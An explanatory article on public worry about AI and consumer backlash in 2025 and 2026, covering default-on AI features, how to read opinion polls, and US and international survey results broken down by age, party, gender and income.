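# Public anxiety about AI and the consumer backlash of 2025 and 2026

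## The AI rollout, and how public feeling about it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an everyday consumer product in the mid-2020s, and much of the public began to use it without growing to like it. In 2025 and 2026, the number of users kept rising, while pollsters repeatedly found more people worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. Writers on the subject use "AI anxiety" to mean everyday worry, not a clinical condition, and "AI backlash" to mean action against AI or the firms that sell it, such as avoiding it, switching it off, complaining, boycotting, protesting or voting against it. The evidence on both varies widely in quality, from national surveys of thousands of adults to reader polls on gadget sites.

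### How generative AI reached the public

Most of the argument concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. The American company OpenAI brought it to a mass audience in November 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot, or program that people use by conversing with it. In its first months, people had to seek out ChatGPT to use it. Over the next few years, the large technology firms added similar systems to products people already had, often turning them on without asking.

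Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was early to roll out AI. Fortune (2024) reported that its assistant, Meta AI, had reached the United States and 13 other countries by May 2024. Users who wanted Facebook without it could use a crude version of the site that Meta meant for old phones on slow connections. Google put AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, at the top of its search results. A writer at Santa Clara University quoted Google's help page: "Features cannot be turned off." Users can only switch to a "Web" filter after each search.

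How hard it is to turn off AI features depends on the company. According to Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, Apple turned its AI features on by default in system updates, but one switch turns them all off, and Samsung keeps most of its switches on a single page. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into the Windows taskbar, Word and Excel. Owners of the Home edition of Windows 11 can uninstall it, but owners of the Pro edition have to edit the system configuration, and everyone has to disable it separately in each Office program. Google offers no off switch for the writing tools in Docs and Slides, and Meta offers none for Meta AI as a whole. Kaspersky, a security-software firm, reported that within six months Microsoft began installing Copilot automatically for people with its desktop Office apps and Google activated Gemini for every Chrome user in the United States.

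AI also appeared in places where people could not turn it off. Companies had customers go through chatbots before reaching customer-service staff, advertisers made commercials with image and video generators, and social media feeds filled up with "slop", low-quality content mass-produced with AI. In July 2026 Meta let its new image generator, Muse Image, use photos from every public Instagram account as reference material unless the owner opted out. Users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta withdrew the feature within a week (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*).

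By the autumn of 2026, advice on avoiding AI had become a small genre. On 1 October, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation published *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training*, and the British consumer body Which? published *How to remove AI from your life*. Morgan, who wrote the Which? guide, called AI "increasingly tricky to avoid".

### Four things that "backlash" can mean

Press coverage tends to treat everything negative about AI as one phenomenon. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), for example, opens with a Florida executive who was booed for telling graduating students that AI was the next Industrial Revolution. It then cites a Gallup survey in which 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI, an Economist/YouGov poll in which more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and signs that the backlash was slowing the industry. The Gallup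 figure measures feelings, while the Economist/YouGov figure has more to do with what people expect AI to bring. Booing is an action, though one that takes little effort, and a slowdown in the industry would result from actions that the booing crowd may have had no part in.

It helps to distinguish people's feelings about AI from their expectations, their behaviour as consumers and their actions as citizens. Feelings include worry, anger, hope and boredom. Expectations, such as lost jobs or better medicine, can turn out right or wrong, unlike feelings. As consumers, people buy and use AI products, cancel them, switch them off, or pay extra to avoid them. As citizens, they vote, protest, sue, or oppose a data centre (a building full of computers that runs AI and other online services) at a council meeting. Researchers learn about feelings and expectations almost entirely by asking people.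 Sales records and software logs show purchases and use, while ballots, court filings and the minutes of public meetings record civic action.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a 2026 survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. In this survey, therefore, knowing that someone uses AI daily barely helps predict whether they worry about it.

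### How to read a poll

How a pollster finds people to ask is one of the most important things about a poll. In a *probability sample*, the pollster draws names, addresses or phone numbers at random, so that almost everyone in the population has a known chance of being asked. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, sends letters to addresses picked at random from a list of all US home addresses, and people can't volunteer. In an *opt-in panel*, people sign themselves up, often after seeing an online advertisement that promises a reward for each survey.

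Paying people to take surveys attracts cheats. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* on threats to polling, published in May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods, compared the incentives to cheat. Someone running five bot accounts on opt-in sites, each filling in 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could hypothetically make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel gets fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month.

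Human cheats, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, have already produced false headlines. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The following month Pew Research Center put the same question, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 adults on its random panel, and only 3% of under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group, according to its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Opposition to legal abortion among under-30s was also lower on Pew's panel, at 23% compared with 48% in the opt-in poll. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" to finish quickly, and many seem to pass themselves off as young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past the screening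 questions.

Pollsters can try to filter out bogus respondents, with mixed success. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three methods on Pew Research Center's opt-in sample of 11,114 people. Of these, 9,151 passed a set of trap questions, 5,745 passed an automated screening program, and Pew could match only 3,977 to official voter records. Matching to voter records, the strictest filter, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents along with bogus ones.

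Kennedy grants that an opt-in poll may come close to a random one on a simple question put to all adults, such as whether they approve of the president. She also grants that random polls go wrong when pollsters weight them badly. Weighting means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. An opt-in figure for the whole public on a plain question about AI therefore deserves some credence, but a figure for "Gen Z", the kind that makes a good headline, deserves much less.

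The *margin of error* covers something narrower, the luck of the draw. If a pollster repeated the same random survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share near one half, the margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of people who answered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five probability surveys on AI, the smallest with 1,320 respondents and the largest with 3,488. The rule gives margins of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and weighting pushes the real ones somewhat higher. Two consequences are easy to forget:

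- A subgroup has a much wider margin than the whole. If a fifth of the 1,320 are under 30, the margin for them is about six points.
- A *change* between two polls carries the error of both. Between two surveys of 1,320 people, a shift of three points could easily be chance.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't apply to polls whose respondents choose themselves. *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026) included a reader poll in which 64% of 104 voters wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more. The formula would give a margin of about nine points, but that figure would be meaningless because the voters were people who had opened an article about getting away from AI.

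Wording comes next, and with AI the most important detail is whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the 2026 survey that Roser used, 37% took the middle answer and only 9% chose excitement. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and there 34% picked good. It would be wrong to conclude that one pollster had found four times as many optimists. People with mixed feelings have to lean one way when there is no middle to stand on, and both sides grow. (The two questions also differ in another respect, since one is about a feeling and the other about an expectation, so the gap is not a clean measure of the middle answer alone.)

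A cleaner way to measure such effects is to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Pew did this in January 2002, when it asked what President Bush should focus on. Given a choice between domestic policy and "foreign policy", 52% chose domestic policy, but only 33% did when the alternative was "the war on terrorism". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes many such cases and also shows that the preceding question can change the answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did when the interviewer had just asked them about Bush's performance.

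Only a repeated question can show a trend. Pew's rule is to keep the wording identical, put the question in a similar place in the questionnaire, and watch for effects when a survey moves from telephone to web. Pew's AI series departs slightly from this rule. In 2021 the question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions simply say "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same, and Pew reports the results as one trend. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes a second change in a footnote, to its question on chatbot use. Until 2026, Pew asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Use has grown so much since 2024 that the rewording is unlikely to explain most of the increase, but the exact size of the increase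 is less certain than a line on a chart suggests.

### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they want, from *revealed preference*, what their choices show they want. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides an example. When its new chief executive talked in interviews about bringing AI into Firefox, users reacted angrily, and the company hurried out a control that turns off some or all of the browser's AI features. *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026), the chief executive's own account, reports that in the months after the launch about 1% of users turned off all the AI features and 3% turned off particular ones.

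The 1% figure may undercount the people who objected, since many people never open a settings menu, some will not have heard of the switch, and the users who minded most may already have moved to another browser. Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading the figure as affection for AI, and notes that people were more likely to switch off features that felt like generative AI than useful older ones such as translation. Still, the figure suggests that the complaints came from a much smaller group than their volume implied, or from people who did not mind enough to spend a minute in the settings.

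Revealed preference also requires a real choice. When Google puts an AI summary above every search result with no way to turn it off, the number of people who see the summaries reflects Google's choice, not theirs. The same goes for any "user" total that includes people whose phone or office software came with AI already running. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) describes a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their own use of AI, but most of them thought that avoiding exposure to it was difficult or impossible. The most informative evidence comes from situations in which people can accept or refuse AI and must give something up, ideally money, for their choice.

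Marketers call this mismatch the "say-do gap". A columnist for MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, describes consumers' professed dislike of AI as "a performance of their values" that they drop when they want to remove a stranger from a holiday photo. Some of it may be, but a person can find a photo tool handy and still fear what AI will do to their job. Using a tool shows whether people find it useful, and most poll questions about AI are about something else.

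### Surveys from firms with something to sell

Much of the published data on AI comes from companies that sell products to fix the problems the data show. WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells a program that runs on top of other workplace software and guides employees through it. Its report *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) draws on online surveys of 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office workers at large employers in 14 countries. In the press release *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), WalkMe announced that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand "at least once in the past 30 days", and that another 33% had not used AI at all. The company said this amounted to "outright rejection".

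WalkMe's 54% would include someone who uses AI every day but once wrote an email unaided. Its full report counts more than half of workers as weekly users of AI and a quarter as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with mass rejection. Of the third who have never used AI, the company writes, "They're not resisting. They haven't been reached." Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, added this third to the 54% and called the total "roughly eight in 10", though the two sum to 87%. Fortune reported in its headline that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse adoption mandates", though neither of WalkMe's figures measures refusal of a mandate. The article left out the words "at least once" and mentioned only near its end WalkMe's remark that the third who had never used AI were not resisting it.

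An independent agency ran WalkMe's surveys, and the company publishes its sample sizes, so there is no need to suspect it of inventing anything. The slant comes from which questions it asked and which findings it put first. The report finds that workers who get guidance inside their software, which is what WalkMe sells, are far more likely to feel confident with AI, and its last pages invite the reader to request a demo. A week later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, compared the WalkMe figures with a survey from Plaid, a firm that connects financial apps to bank accounts, in which half of Americans said that managing money without AI would soon feel outdated. The article presents the contrast as a paradox, but the companies' commercial interests explain much of it. WalkMe makes its money from the problem of unused software and asked about that, while Plaid asked about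 the future of the financial apps it depends on.

Prolific, a company that sells access to online survey participants, funded a study of how many such participants are chatbots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as likely chatbot output, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They used only participants with high approval ratings, so chatbots may be more common in ordinary samples. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer at the University of California, Davis, who studies the integrity of online survey data and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist who had turned down an invitation to collaborate, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outside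 researchers use the detection tool that the result depends on.

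## US opinion polls: how worried people are, and who has become more worried

The Pew Research Center and Gallup have each asked random samples of US adults its own fixed question about AI year after year, and their trends differ. In Pew's polls, worry jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed level since. In Gallup's polls, run with Bentley University, worry fell in 2024, held steady in 2025, and rose in 2026 almost to its starting level. Most of the difference comes from people over 30. Among younger adults, both pollsters found a similar steep rise in worry that began after 2024.

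### The two long series

Pew asks its concerned-or-excited question about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". It always puts the mixed answer last, and varies which of the other two people see first. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six surveys, in percentages:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
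| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents (Pew Research Center, 2025). At those sample sizes, the difference between 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance.

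Pew's rewording of its question after 2021 seems to have mattered little, since the old and new wordings gave almost the same results a year apart, though a real shift in opinion could have cancelled out an effect of the wording. Opinion shifted much more over the eight months after the December 2022 survey, which began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. With the wording unchanged, concern rose 14 points, while the mixed answer fell ten points and excitement fell five. On balance, most of the increase in concern came from people who previously had mixed feelings.

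Worry could have grown more intense since 2023 even though Pew's results have stayed level, because its question measures which of two feelings is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 could give the same answer both times.

Gallup asks for a verdict on AI's effects. Respondents choose whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The company surveys members of its randomly recruited panel on the web each spring:

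| Survey dates | Respondents | More harm | Equal | More good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | 40 | 50 | about 10 |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 31 | 56 | 13 |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31 | 57 | 12 |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | 39 | 52 | 9 |

The sample in the first row comes from Bentley-Gallup (2023). Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the share answering "more harm" fell nine points in the following year, which is far too large a drop to be chance with more than 5,000 people in each sample. Most of that drop went to the middle answer, and the share of optimists never rose above 13%. Gallup read the 2025 results as a sign that Americans were growing more comfortable with AI. A year later, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that attitudes had become more negative, even though the share of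 people who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% to 70% in two years.

Quinnipiac University, which phones randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, has a shorter series that asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good "when it comes to your day-to-day life", with no middle answer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, "more harm" rose from 44% to 55% and "more good" fell from 38% to 34% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so the net shift to "more harm" came more from the undecided than from the optimists. On education, the "more harm" share also rose, from 54% to 64%.

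Between spring 2025 and summer 2026, the share of respondents expecting or seeing harm rose eight points in Gallup's polling and eleven in Quinnipiac's, while Pew's measure of concern rose two. This may be partly because Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about harm, while Pew asked about feelings. The figures by age may also help explain the difference.

### Age: a flat total with opposite movements inside it

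McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break Pew's series down into four age groups. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2023–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
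| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 | −2 |

In 2023 worry rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Since then the national figure has stayed at 52% because changes in different age groups have roughly cancelled out. Under-30s went from the least worried group to the second most worried, while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of American adults, people aged 30 to 49 a third, and each of the two older groups a little under a quarter. Weighted by these shares, the changes since 2023 among under-30s added about 2.6 points to the national figure and those among 30–49s added 1.0, while 50–64s subtracted 2.8 and over-65s subtracted 0.5, for a net change of about +0.3.

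Two ordinary explanations can't account for shifts of this size. One is chance. A fifth of 3,488 people is about 700, which gives the under-30s a margin of about four points, and a comparison of two such groups a margin of between five and six. The rise of 13 points clears that easily. The fall among the 50–64s does too, and it came in steps of three, four and five points, always downwards. (Any one of those steps could be noise.)

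The other is turnover, because an age group contains different people every year. Between 2023 and 2026, people who had been 27 to 29 left the youngest group and people who had been 15 to 17 joined it, so about a quarter of the group was new. If everyone else had stayed at 42%, 94% of the newcomers would need to be worried to bring the total to 55%. Nothing suggests that they are, which means many people who were already adults in 2023 must have changed their minds. Among the 50–64s, turnover might explain two or three points of the twelve, because the people who joined came from a less worried generation than those who left.

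Gallup also found growing worry among young adults, using a different panel and a different question from Pew's. The share of under-30s who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same years were 42%, 39%, 47% and 55%. The yearly changes were similar, at −3, +9 and +11 points in Gallup's polls and −3, +8 and +8 in Pew's. This agreement makes the rise among young adults the best-supported trend in American polling on AI.

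The mismatch between the two series must therefore come from people over 30. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, Gallup's totals imply that the share of over-30s who thought AI did more harm than good fell from about 43% in 2023 to 32% and then 30%, before rising to 37% in 2026. The same calculation with Pew's totals puts the share who were more concerned than excited at roughly 55%, 54%, 51% and 51%. Gallup itself noticed that people over 30 drove the fall in 2024. It is unclear why so many older adults stopped telling Gallup that AI did more harm than good in the year after ChatGPT arrived, while they went on telling Pew that it made them more concerned than excited.

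The most likely explanation is that older Americans rarely move out of Pew's "more concerned than excited" group because doing so requires feeling at least as much excitement as concern, and they feel very little excitement about AI. Among those over 65, the "more excited" share has been 4% in every survey since 2023. Gallup's question is about harm and good, so a retired person who expected a catastrophe in 2023 and had not seen one by 2024 could move to "equal amounts of harm and good" without liking AI any better. This explanation also fits the past year, when answers to both questions about harm changed sharply and answers to Pew's did not. It fits the 50–64s less well, because their answers to Pew did change, and kept changing in 2026 while Gallup's totals were rising again. They had not become more hopeful about work either, as a slightly larger share of them expected AI to lead to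 job losses in 2026 than in 2024. McClain and Park offer no explanation for the fall, and another survey or two would help before drawing firm conclusions from it.

Which generation looks most negative also depends on whether a poll asks how people feel about AI or what they think its effects will be. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reported that older Americans were generally less concerned than younger ones about AI's total impact on society. A Pew survey in spring 2025, which asked a different question, found over-65s nine points more concerned than under-30s. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked about day-to-day life, the "more harm" share was 55% among Gen Z adults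 (born from 1997 to 2008) and 58% among baby boomers, which is no real difference. Young adults stand out much less when pollsters ask about their daily routine or how anxious they feel than when pollsters ask what AI will do to society.

### How the list of answers changes the number of optimists

The polls also seem to differ on how many Americans like AI. In an October 2026 survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, a fourth pollster, Ipsos, asked whether AI was good or bad for society. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said bad and 42% said good. The 42% is more than four times the 9% who count as positive in the latest Pew and Gallup surveys.

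The five probability surveys that Roser compared are these four and one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania. All five found more negative answers than positive ones. The four with the widest spread of results look like this:

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
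| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Their feelings about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in their day-to-day life | 55 | none | 34 |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57 | none | 42 |

The negative share is between 52% and 57% in three of the four polls. The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, depending almost entirely on whether the poll offers a middle answer.

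The table also gives a rough idea of which way people in the middle lean. If Gallup's respondents had faced the Ipsos question, which has no middle option, about 33 of the 52 points in the middle would have had to go to "good" and 18 to "bad" to match the Ipsos result. The ambivalent half of the public would therefore lean towards AI by nearly two to one, and by more if we start from Pew's figures. This is loose arithmetic, because the questions differ in subject as well as in their answers, and the surveys were several months apart. But it does explain how "only 9% are positive" and "42% say AI is good for society" can both be true of the same country. The 42% includes many people who see real benefits and real harms and, when made to choose, narrowly favour the benefits.

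Firm opinion is much more lopsided. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good.

In separate questions in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited. The figures total 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both, and the true overlap is probably larger. Headlines that divide people into the worried and the enthusiastic leave this group out.

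### Society and oneself

People expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, but the share who said it was bad for society was 15 points higher than the share who said it was good. Pew found the same pattern in February 2026, when it asked about the next 20 years and offered a middle answer. It found that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one. More people were unsure about the effect on themselves (19%) than on society (13%).

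People may be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves because they judge the personal effect partly from experience and the social effect mostly from what they read and hear. Their pessimism about society could still be right, since finding a chatbot useful for recipes teaches them very little about what AI will do to elections or schools.

Quinnipiac's result does not fit this picture well, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives and 55% still expected AI to do more harm than good. The wording may explain some of the difference. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do, while ABC News describes the Ipsos answers as judgements that AI *is* good or bad for people, and someone can be content with AI now and still expect it to do harm later. The Ipsos question alone is not enough to show that Americans are relaxed about AI in their own lives.

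Many young adults are pessimistic about AI's effects on themselves as well as on society. In Pew's February survey, 37% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally, compared with 28% of people aged 50 and over.

### How Democrats became the more worried party

When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concern about AI was more common among Republicans than Democrats. That year 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025). By 2023, 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were. In 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. By June 2026 concern was more common among Democrats, at 56% to 49%, according to figures that Pew published that September and Roser quotes.

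In 2023, concern about AI was 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by 2026 it was seven points higher among Democrats. Over that period, it fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten among Democrats. Nearly all of the Republican fall came before June 2025, while half of the Democratic rise came after that. Democrats' reaction to the Trump administration's embrace of AI explains only part of this shift. Concern among Democrats had already risen 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, when it was rising everywhere.

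The change of president probably played some part. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris Poll of company reputations, noted that the two parties held about the same view of AI companies in 2024 but had split by 2026. It linked the split to an administration that favours deregulation and building more infrastructure. It also said that Democrats had almost no favourable view of these companies, which seems at odds with another figure it reported, that 35% of Democrats (compared with 44% of Republicans) said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The poll is decent evidence that the parties have diverged on AI companies, but weak on how far.

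The party gap looks wider when pollsters measure strong concern about AI rather than any concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 11 points. The gap in the share who were *very* concerned was 21 points (49% and 28%). The Ipsos survey found something closer to a real disagreement. In that survey, 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents called AI bad for society, but Republicans called it good by 51% to 47%. Most Republicans (57%) also said AI was good for them personally, while most Democrats (55%) said it was bad for them.

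YouGov's polls, which use an opt-in panel, show a similar pattern. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45%, then 44%). In another YouGov poll, from September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

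Some of the party trend and some of the age trend probably reflect the same people, because young adults lean Democratic and a rise in concern in one group will show up in the other. Falling concern among Republicans could similarly explain the drop among 50–64s from 2023 to 2025, but not their further five-point drop the following year, when the Republican figure hardly changed. It also doesn't explain why concern has barely dropped since 2023 among over-65s, who also lean Republican.

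Only about one in ten Republicans and one in ten Democrats told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI.

### Women and men

The gap between women and men gets less attention than the gap between the parties, though it is wider on some questions. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 26% of women and 42% of men expected more good. Chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven points between two halves of a sample this size, so the 12-point gap in expected harm is probably real. On the same question, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected more harm, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

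Men and women differ most clearly on AI in health care. Men thought it would do more good than harm, by 51% to 36%, while women thought the opposite, by 53% to 35%. Women were also more likely to be very concerned about AI in general (44%, compared with 32% of men).

Lack of knowledge about AI looks like a poor explanation for women's greater pessimism. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 72% of men and 57% of women called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, and those who claimed more knowledge generally worried less. But in Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting more harm was 54% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 53% among those who knew a good amount, 55% among those who knew some and 61% among those who knew hardly anything. Men and women differ only a little in how they spread across those four groups. As a rough estimate, knowledge alone would make women's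 "more harm" figure less than one point higher than men's, while the actual gap is 12 points. These are people's own ratings of their knowledge, and men may rate themselves more generously.

In Quinnipiac's data, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The people who knew least were mainly unexcited, with 54% saying they were "not excited at all".

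Views also differed by income. On Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life, people in households with incomes above $200,000 were the only group with more optimists than pessimists, with 52% expecting more good than harm and 41% the reverse. Among those with less than $50,000, 60% expected more harm and 26% more good. The high-income subgroup must be small, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but the share of optimists rises with income across all four bands, apart from a tie in the middle.

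### Is AI moving too fast?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said so, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In late September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 members of a randomly recruited panel a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the centre's results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

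The 63% in February and 64% in September don't show whether opinion changed, because the two polls offered different lists of answers. The September results add up to 99% without an "unsure" group. Leaving out Pew's unsure respondents raises its "too quickly" share to 75%, which would make September's 64% a fall. If they would all have said "about right" when pressed, opinion hardly moved. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth without a pollster who repeats the same question. YouGov asked about pace twice within a month, with slightly different wording. In its poll of 9–11 May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) reports that majorities of every party and age group said the same in its next poll, from 29 May to 1 June.

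The polls find that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but they differ on the size of the gap between the parties. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said it was advancing too quickly. In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans. The difference may come from comparing an opt-in panel with a random one. Republicans may also have changed their minds over the summer, as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump argued against one because of competition with China.

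The two polls also disagree about young people. In YouGov's poll, under-45s were a little more relaxed about the pace of AI, with 28% calling it about right compared with 18% of older people. In the September poll, under-30s were more worried about the pace than people over 60. The September poll deserves more trust here because it used a random sample, and its result agrees with the trend that both Pew and Gallup found.

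People can also be surprised by how fast AI is developing without being troubled by it. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast as they expected and 8% said more slowly. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who took part in the September poll, told the Associated Press that AI was wonderful for some purposes but could make people lazy and weaken personal connections. She expected it to keep progressing quickly, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

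## Polls in other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, but the size of the gap between them and others depends on how pollsters recruit respondents. When interviewers phone or visit random samples, worried people outnumber excited ones almost everywhere. In online polls, large majorities in several Asian countries say AI excites them. Most of the evidence for the common claim that richer countries are more negative about AI also comes from online polls.

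### One question in 25 countries

In early 2025 Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 24 countries outside the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025) combines those 28,333 interviews with American results from June 2025. Pew surveyed people by phone in 13 of the 24 countries, in person at home in ten, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. The table gives percentages for 12 of the 25 countries. Its last two columns show the shares who had heard or read "a lot" about AI and who trusted their own country to regulate it effectively.

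| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard a lot | Trust own country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 45 | 37 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 44 | 65 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 34 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 41 | 57 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 18 | 74 |
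| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 72 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 21 | 55 |
| Median of all 25 | 34 | 42 | 16 | 34 | 55 |

The United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were mainly concerned about AI. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In most of the other countries, the most common answer was a mix of concern and excitement.

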